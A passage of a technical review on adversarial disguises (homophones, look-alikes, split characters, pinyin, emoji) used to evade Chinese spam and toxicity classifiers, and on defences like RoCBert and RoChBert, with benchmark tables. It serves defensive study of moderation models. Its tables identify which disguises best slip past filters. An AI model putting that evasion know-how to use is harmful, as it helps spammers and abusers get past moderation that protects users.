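There is a good argument that sound and shape embeddings still constrain an attacker who adapts, because human readers use the same cues. An attacker who avoids both must rely on context alone to convey the meaning, which leaves fewer disguises that people can read. Many other defences depend on a technical peculiarity of the model, which an attacker can work around without making the text harder for people to read. The NoIndex tokenizer also shows that some protection can remain when the attacker fully knows the defence, although only against exact homophones.

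### Is heavily altered text still readable?

Unlimited attacks on RoChBert have high success rates, but Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers have to change more words to get past it, which makes the altered text harder to understand. This is a real drawback for a gambling advertiser, who needs customers to be able to read the advertisement.

Alteration below the 20% cap does little to stop people from classifying texts correctly. In *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared people with BERT on texts altered to mislead the model. The table shows the percentage of texts each classified correctly before and after the attack.

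| Texts | Share altered, % | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping reviews | 16.6 | 93.7 → 34.0 | 95.2 → 94.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 15.0 | 94.5 → 32.3 | 97.0 → 94.6 |
| Text messages (spam or not) | 18.0 | 97.0 → 63.4 | 98.7 → 96.7 |
| News in ten classes | 17.9 | 93.4 → 52.2 | 95.0 → 92.8 |

People lost at most 2.4 points, so an attack that stays within the cap should count as a full success. Attacks within the cap still succeed after RoChBert is applied, about a third of the time on reviews under TextBugger, and these failures would matter in practice.

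Less is known about text with 40% or 60% of its characters replaced, the levels at which Zhang and colleagues' reply would have to hold. The share of altered characters is a crude measure of readability, because some swaps are much easier to read than others. In *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023), four volunteers rated texts altered by five attacks, and homophone swaps preserved the meaning best. People also solved almost all of Yue and colleagues' puzzles with every character swapped, although famous idioms are easier to recover than ordinary sentences. Even so, filter designers shouldn't assume that a high share of altered characters makes a message useless.

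### Later attacks on other models

Researchers have continued to develop attacks on Chinese classifiers since 2022, but mostly against encoders without sound or shape:

| Study | Models attacked |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) | CNN, LSTM, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) | BERT, RoBERTa |

*ChatGPT in Threefold* also attacks BERT and ChatGPT. Testing RoCBert and RoChBert against Wang, Yang and colleagues' attack would be particularly informative, because the attack scores substitutes by both sound and shape. Across six models and five datasets, it succeeded 97.3% of the time on average and altered only 12.3% of the characters.

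These studies do show what plain adversarial training achieves against newer attacks. On shopping reviews, Wang, Yang and colleagues retrained BERT with 500 altered texts added to its training data, which lowered their attack's success rate from 97.1% to 61.4%. Wang, Liu and colleagues lowered theirs from 63.7% to 46.5%. RoChBert would need lower success rates than these under the same attacks to justify its graph.

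Xiong and colleagues' defence study attacked RoCBert, but with the older Argot method and swaps from a character graph. Wang, Yang and colleagues have published their code, so testing RoCBert against the newer attacks should be fairly easy, provided the attack program gives the model pronunciation and shape IDs as well as token IDs.

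## Do the gains extend to alterations absent from training?

Spammers keep inventing disguises, so a filter should ideally cope with ones its developers didn't anticipate. Su and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report that their models resist "unknown" attacks, but an attack can be unknown to a model in three ways:

- The texts are new. A filter that has trained on 菠菜 ("spinach") in place of 博彩 ("gambling") meets the same swap in a different advertisement.
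- The search is new. A different program chooses which characters to alter, but it alters them in familiar ways.
- The perturbation type is new. A filter that has trained only on homophones and look-alikes meets 采彡, the split form of 彩.

Only new types of alteration are relevant here. Nearly every test uses new texts, and a new search for alterations that fool a model mainly shows how well it resists a determined attacker. A substitution can also be new within a familiar type, such as a homophone absent from a filter's training data. In Yin and Wan's spelling experiments, sound and shape embeddings helped somewhat with such substitutions, but the models had trained on many others of the same kind.

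### The overlap between RoCBert's training and its tests

Su and colleagues describe the attacks on their five main tasks as a test of "zeroshot generalization to unknown attacks". That description largely fits the rival encoders, although MacBERT had some preparation for synonym swaps because its pretraining replaces some words with similar ones and has the model restore the originals. It doesn't fit RoCBert, whose pretraining covered nine types of perturbation. The ADV attack uses the same program that generated RoCBert's pretraining examples, and the TextFooler attack replaces words with synonyms, which is one of the nine types.

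Argot looks more independent because other researchers developed it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*, describe its five alterations, and each has a counterpart in RoCBert's pretraining:

| Argot | RoCBert's pretraining | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Synonyms | RoCBert's generator replaces only nouns and adjectives |
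| Shuffling the characters of a word | Swapping neighbouring characters | None in two-character words |
| Splitting characters | Splitting characters | Argot splits only characters with certain layouts |
| Look-alikes | Look-alikes | The lists of similar characters come from different sources |
| Homophones | Homophones, ignoring tone | Argot also uses near-homophones |

Only Argot's near-homophones differ substantially from the alterations in RoCBert's training. Argot treats "in" and "ing" as interchangeable, for example, so it can replace 信 (xìn, "letter") with 幸 (xìng, "luck"), whereas RoCBert's generator only swaps homophones whose pinyin has the same letters. RoCBert may still handle near-homophones, because its pinyin embedding adds up one vector per letter and the two syllables differ only by a "g". In a small-scale comparison, accuracy under Argot fell from 44.59% to 35.67% when Su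 and colleagues built the pinyin embedding from longer fragments. They suspect that fragments learned from unaltered text no longer fit once an attack changes the letters, but they don't report results for near-homophones separately.

In these tests, RoCBert kept much of its robustness when attacks chose which characters to alter in a new way. ADV picks characters that are informative in general, while TextFooler and Argot pick those that most affect the classifier under attack. On question matching, RoCBert lost 1.4 points under ADV and 13.3 under Argot. ERNIE-Gram, which did best of the other models on unaltered text, lost 25.1 under Argot.

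### RoChBert's "unknown attack" test

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on texts altered by TextBugger to protect it, then attacked it with PWWS and random swaps. The table shows PWWS's success rates, in per cent, against this model, plain BERT, and a version of RoChBert trained on texts altered by PWWS.

| Task | Plain BERT, unlimited | Trained on TextBugger | Trained on PWWS | Plain BERT, limited | Trained on TextBugger | Trained on PWWS |
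|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and product reviews | 83.62 | 64.87 | 65.18 | 67.66 | 28.06 | 31.63 |
| Film reviews | 76.70 | 63.20 | 68.67 | 61.06 | 27.27 | 46.70 |
| News in five classes | 81.31 | 81.08 | 66.35 | 25.64 | 6.95 | 5.11 |
| Sentence inference (OCNLI) | 58.68 | 43.80 | 43.58 | 42.29 | 30.55 | 29.73 |

Under the 20% cap, training BERT on TextBugger protected it against PWWS about as well as training on PWWS did, and much better on film reviews. Without the cap, training on TextBugger barely changed PWWS's success rate on news, and the success rate of random swaps fell only from 80.59% to 79.86%. Zhang and colleagues write that both the limited and the unlimited rates "decreased greatly", which is wrong for unlimited attacks on news. However, PWWS did have to alter 62% of the characters on average, up from 45%.

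The good results probably reflect how similar the training and test attacks were. PWWS originally replaced words with synonyms and similar names, but Zhang and colleagues changed it to use words that sound or look like the originals. They made the same change to TextBugger and used the same kinds of substitute in training and testing. If they had kept the synonyms in PWWS, the test would have included a type of alteration absent from training.

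They also argue that their character graph protects against unknown attacks because it contains general knowledge of sound and shape. This is plausible for new swaps between characters that the graph connects, but not for pinyin spellings, since the graph contains no letters.

Zhang and colleagues leave other types of alteration to simple rules and to adversarial training, which they expect to handle synonyms easily. A rule that deletes symbols between Chinese characters would turn 博\*彩 back into 博彩, but it would not remove an inserted Chinese character.

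Rejoining split characters is riskier, because the parts can form a normal word. 女子 ("woman") consists of the two halves of 好 ("good"), so a rule would need context to distinguish the word from a split character. Abbreviations are harder still. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* gives the example of "SR", which can stand for 杀人 (shā rén, "to kill someone") or 生日 (shēngrì, "birthday").

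### Which embeddings survive which alteration

The encoders' designs suggest which new perturbation types they should handle. In the table, "fixed" means that an embedding stays the same, "moves" means that it changes, and "missing" means that the replacement has no embedding with the relevant information. The entries for RoCBert assume the letter sums described in the paper, not the pronunciation table in the downloadable model. The last column shows whether Su and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues tested ChineseBERT on each type. ChineseBERT had no training on generated homophones, look-alikes or other disguises.

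| Alteration | Token | Pinyin | Glyph | Should sound and shape help? | Tested on ChineseBERT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-tone homophone (微 → 威) | moves | fixed | moves | yes | only mixed with other types |
| Different-tone homophone (博 → 菠) | moves | fixed in RoCBert, moves partly in ChineseBERT | moves | yes, especially in RoCBert | only mixed |
| Look-alike with a different sound (微 → 徵) | moves | moves | moves, ideally only a little | somewhat | only mixed |
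| Split character (彩 → 采彡) | two replace one | usually moves | two replace one | only if the model can combine the parts | only mixed |
| Pinyin letters (博彩 → bocai) | missing | missing in ChineseBERT, spread over the letters in RoCBert | missing | only in RoCBert | only mixed |
| Inserted character (博彩 → 博九彩) | fixed | fixed | fixed | no | only mixed |
| Synonym (博彩 → 赌钱) | moves, often only a little | moves | moves | no | yes |
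| Emoji (博彩 → 🎰) | missing | missing | missing | no | no |

RoCBert has an advantage with pinyin spellings because it uses the same vectors for Latin letters in a text as for the letters of a character's pinyin. The pinyin embedding of 博 is v<sub>b</sub> + v<sub>o</sub>. If an advertiser writes "bo" instead, v<sub>b</sub> and v<sub>o</sub> enter the model at two neighbouring positions. The input still contains the information about the sound, but the encoder's layers have to combine the two vectors.

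Su and colleagues trained RoCBert's image network so that when a character is split in two, the vectors of its parts add up to roughly the vector of the whole. Splitting 彩 into 采彡 also happens to preserve the sound for the pinyin embedding, since 采 and 彩 are both pronounced cǎi. Splitting 加 (jiā, "to add") into 力 (lì) and 口 (kǒu) loses the sound.

Inserting a character between 博 and 彩 doesn't change their embeddings. The damage comes from the extra character, whose sound and shape don't mark it as something to ignore. An emoji has neither a Chinese pronunciation nor the shape of the word it replaces, so the model must have learned what the picture means.

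Across Su and colleagues' five main tasks, ChineseBERT leads the best ordinary encoder by an average of 2.5 points under the Argot attack, which uses homophones and look-alikes, and 1.7 points under the TextFooler attack, which uses only synonyms. Pinyin and image embeddings shouldn't help with synonyms, so they may account for less than a point of the lead under Argot. This estimate is rough because Argot also uses some synonyms and the two attacks differ in strength.

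RoCBert's ablation is also discouraging for the embeddings alone. The version without the contrastive loss had not trained on any type of alteration, and it lost almost twice as many points under the Argot attack as the full model. For homophones, the best evidence of a gain comes from Si and colleagues' question-matching test, in which pinyin tokens raised accuracy by one to three points without any homophone training.

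These comparisons do not show whether an encoder trained on some types of alteration learns to use sound and shape against other types. PLOME's results suggest that it may not. The spelling corrector, which had trained on similar characters, did fairly well on pinyin spellings but almost completely failed on split characters.

### Homophones and emoji: ToxiCloakCN

Some newer benchmarks report results for each type of alteration separately. For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) made two altered copies of each of 4,582 online comments, half offensive and half harmless. They replaced about 30% of the characters with homophones in one copy, and replaced words with emoji in the other, choosing the emoji by meaning where possible and otherwise by sound. For instance, a swear word pronounced like 草 ("grass") became a picture of a plant.

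They fine-tuned a BERT classifier and three open language models on COLD, a separate set of comments without these generated alterations, and tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning. These are the F1 scores with Chinese instructions (BERT needs none).

| Model | Unaltered | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
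| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

Every model did worse on altered comments. BERT and GPT-4o had more trouble with homophones, while the three open language models had more trouble with emoji. The drops are modest, partly because Xiao and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging swaps. The wording of the instructions can matter more than the alteration. With English instructions, GPT-4o lost 0.143 on emoji instead of 0.042.

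Xiao and colleagues also added each comment's pinyin to the prompt, a simple remedy that a platform might try instead of a pinyin embedding. With Chinese instructions, this lowered the open models' scores on homophones by about 0.02 to 0.03. They write that it hurt every model, but their results show GPT-4o improving from 0.727 to 0.741.

Even that improvement may be due to chance. When GPT-4o received only pinyin, it scored 0.741 on unaltered comments and 0.723 on homophones, although the pinyin should have been the same in both cases. So adding pinyin to the prompt would probably help greatly with famous idioms, but it did little or nothing for offensive comments.

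The study didn't include an encoder with pinyin or glyph embeddings. Xue and colleagues later tested ChineseBERT on ToxiCloakCN and found it about five points more accurate than RoBERTa. But they used 80% of the dataset for training, so every model had been trained on homophones and emoji before the test. Fine-tuning ChineseBERT on unaltered comments and then testing it on ToxiCloakCN would show how much of its lead remains.

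### Eight types of alteration

*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* covers more types of alteration. Its researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the toxic words in 2,533 comments, then altered those words in eight ways. Four native speakers rated the readability of the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything below 3. That left 20,087 altered comments, with 28% of the characters changed on average.

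The study tested nine language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but no encoder with pinyin or glyph embeddings. The table shows the share of toxic comments that the models detected with a Chinese prompt. On average, they detected 86% of the unaltered toxic comments.

| Alteration | Readability | Average detected, % | Range across models, % |
|---|---|---|---|
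| Homophones | 4.2 | 51 | 39–68 |
| First letters of the pinyin | 3.5 | 57 | 42–79 |
| Look-alikes or missing components | 3.7 | 69 | 60–86 |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 69 | 56–83 |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 74 | 58–90 |
| Shuffled characters | 3.8 | 77 | 64–90 |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 79 | 60–94 |
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 90 | 81–95 |

Homophones were the most effective disguise, even though people found them easy to read. A pinyin embedding should handle this type of alteration best, but unfortunately ChineseBERT and RoCBert weren't among the models tested. A longer prompt with more examples lowered GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for homophones from 44% to 18%.

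High detection rates don't prove that a model can decode the altered text, because every altered comment in the set was toxic. The researchers showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on only ten examples. The table compares the original model with the fine-tuned one and with two methods that only change the prompt. The last column shows the share of harmless comments that each version wrongly flagged.

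| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Split characters detected, % | First letters detected, % | Emoji detected, % | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 30.6 |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.1 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| Instructions to restore the text first | 97.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 3.2 |

The fine-tuned model would flag too many harmless messages to be useful on a real platform. In Su and colleagues' sample of 50,000 user messages, about 2,000 were toxic. With a 98% detection rate and a 30.6% false-alarm rate, the model would catch about 1,960 of these but also flag about 14,700 harmless messages. Training on 20 or 40 examples didn't reduce the false alarms. The researchers also checked the model's explanations and found that it had misread 74% of the split characters.

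Larger training sets can avoid this problem. Ordinary BERT got slightly better on unaltered comments after training with HED-COLD's 7,000 altered comments, some of them harmless. Instructing a model to restore the text before judging it also kept false alarms low. But the instructions name split characters, pinyin abbreviations and emoji, so this result doesn't show how the model would handle a disguise it hadn't been told about.

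More recent models still have trouble with unusual characters. *SinoGlyphBench* tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on split characters and on characters rebuilt from foreign symbols. For example, 加 can become カロ, two letters from a Japanese script. Two people who saw such forms without context identified the original character 99% of the time.

After these alterations, the models' miss rate on harmful texts rose by 6.1 percentage points and their false-positive rate rose by 4.7 points. Altering the words that made a text harmful hurt performance more than altering the words around them. This benchmark didn't include an encoder with pinyin or glyph embeddings either.

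The eight-type dataset could already provide a first test of RoCBert on new types of alteration. Traditional characters, pinyin abbreviations and emoji aren't among the nine types in RoCBert's pretraining, and the dataset has about 2,500 toxic comments for each. Researchers could fine-tune RoCBert on unaltered comments from another source and compare it with an ordinary encoder. They would also have to alter some harmless comments in the same way, to check that the model doesn't flag everything unusual.

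### Leaving out one type at a time

A more general test would be to train a model on every type of alteration except one, test it on the missing type, and repeat this for each type. Eger and Benz (2020) did this in English with RoBERTa in *From Hero to Zéroe*. Their alterations included shuffling letters, removing vowels, inserting symbols and replacing letters with look-alikes. The table shows how much of its original performance the model regained on average, in percentage points, with different training data.

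| Task | The tested type | All types except the tested one | One other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Sentence inference | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 12 | 9 | 7 |

Training on other types of alteration helped with all three tasks, and a mixture helped more than a single type. This supports Su and colleagues' decision to pretrain on a long list of alterations. But theCAPACITY to carry over depended heavily on the task. For toxic comments, the mixture gave three quarters of the gain from training on the tested type, compared with a quarter for parts of speech. Training on one type could also make a model worse at another. After training on shuffled letters, the part-of-speech model did almost eight points worse on text with many inserted symbols.

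The same measure would work for Chinese. For a perturbation type *t*, let B<sub>none</sub> be a model's accuracy on texts with that alteration after training on unaltered text only. Let B<sub>others</sub> be its accuracy after training on all the other types, and B<sub>all</sub> its accuracy after training on every type including *t*. The share of the gain that carries over is

c(t) = (B<sub>others</sub> − B<sub>none</sub>) / (B<sub>all</sub> − B<sub>none</sub>).

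A value of 1 would mean that the model doesn't need examples of the type, and a value of 0 would mean that training on the other types doesn't help.

To find out whether sound and shape embeddings increase this share, researchers would need versions of RoCBert with and without them. With nine types of alteration, that means 22 models: two trained on unaltered text, two trained on all nine types, and 18 trained with one type left out. Pretraining that many full-size models would be very expensive, since Su and colleagues used 64 graphics processors and two terabytes of text for theirs. But their small-scale ablation used a million texts per model, and 22 runs of that size are realistic.

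RoChBert would take less computation to test because it needs only fine-tuning. Its graph records whether two characters are similar in sound or in shape, so researchers could train the model on sound-based swaps alone and attack it with shape-based ones. They would have to leave out pairs such as 微 and 薇, which are similar in both ways.

A test on an alteration left out of training can be too easy if the training included related types. Eger and Benz found that training on one way of removing or replacing letters often helped with others, so leaving out only one of them gives an optimistic result. In Chinese, it would be safer to leave out homophones, near-homophones and pinyin spellings as one group, and look-alikes and split characters as another. The examples left out would also have to be removed from the separate training of RoCBert's image network.

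Any model trained on web pages has already been exposed to some disguised words, such as 菠菜 used to mean gambling. Comparing versions of a model trained on the same web text largely solves this problem, since each has the same chance to learn from such pages. If pinyin embeddings explain how a model handles new disguises, they should help most when its training lacks homophones, and hardly at all when it lacks inserted characters or emoji.
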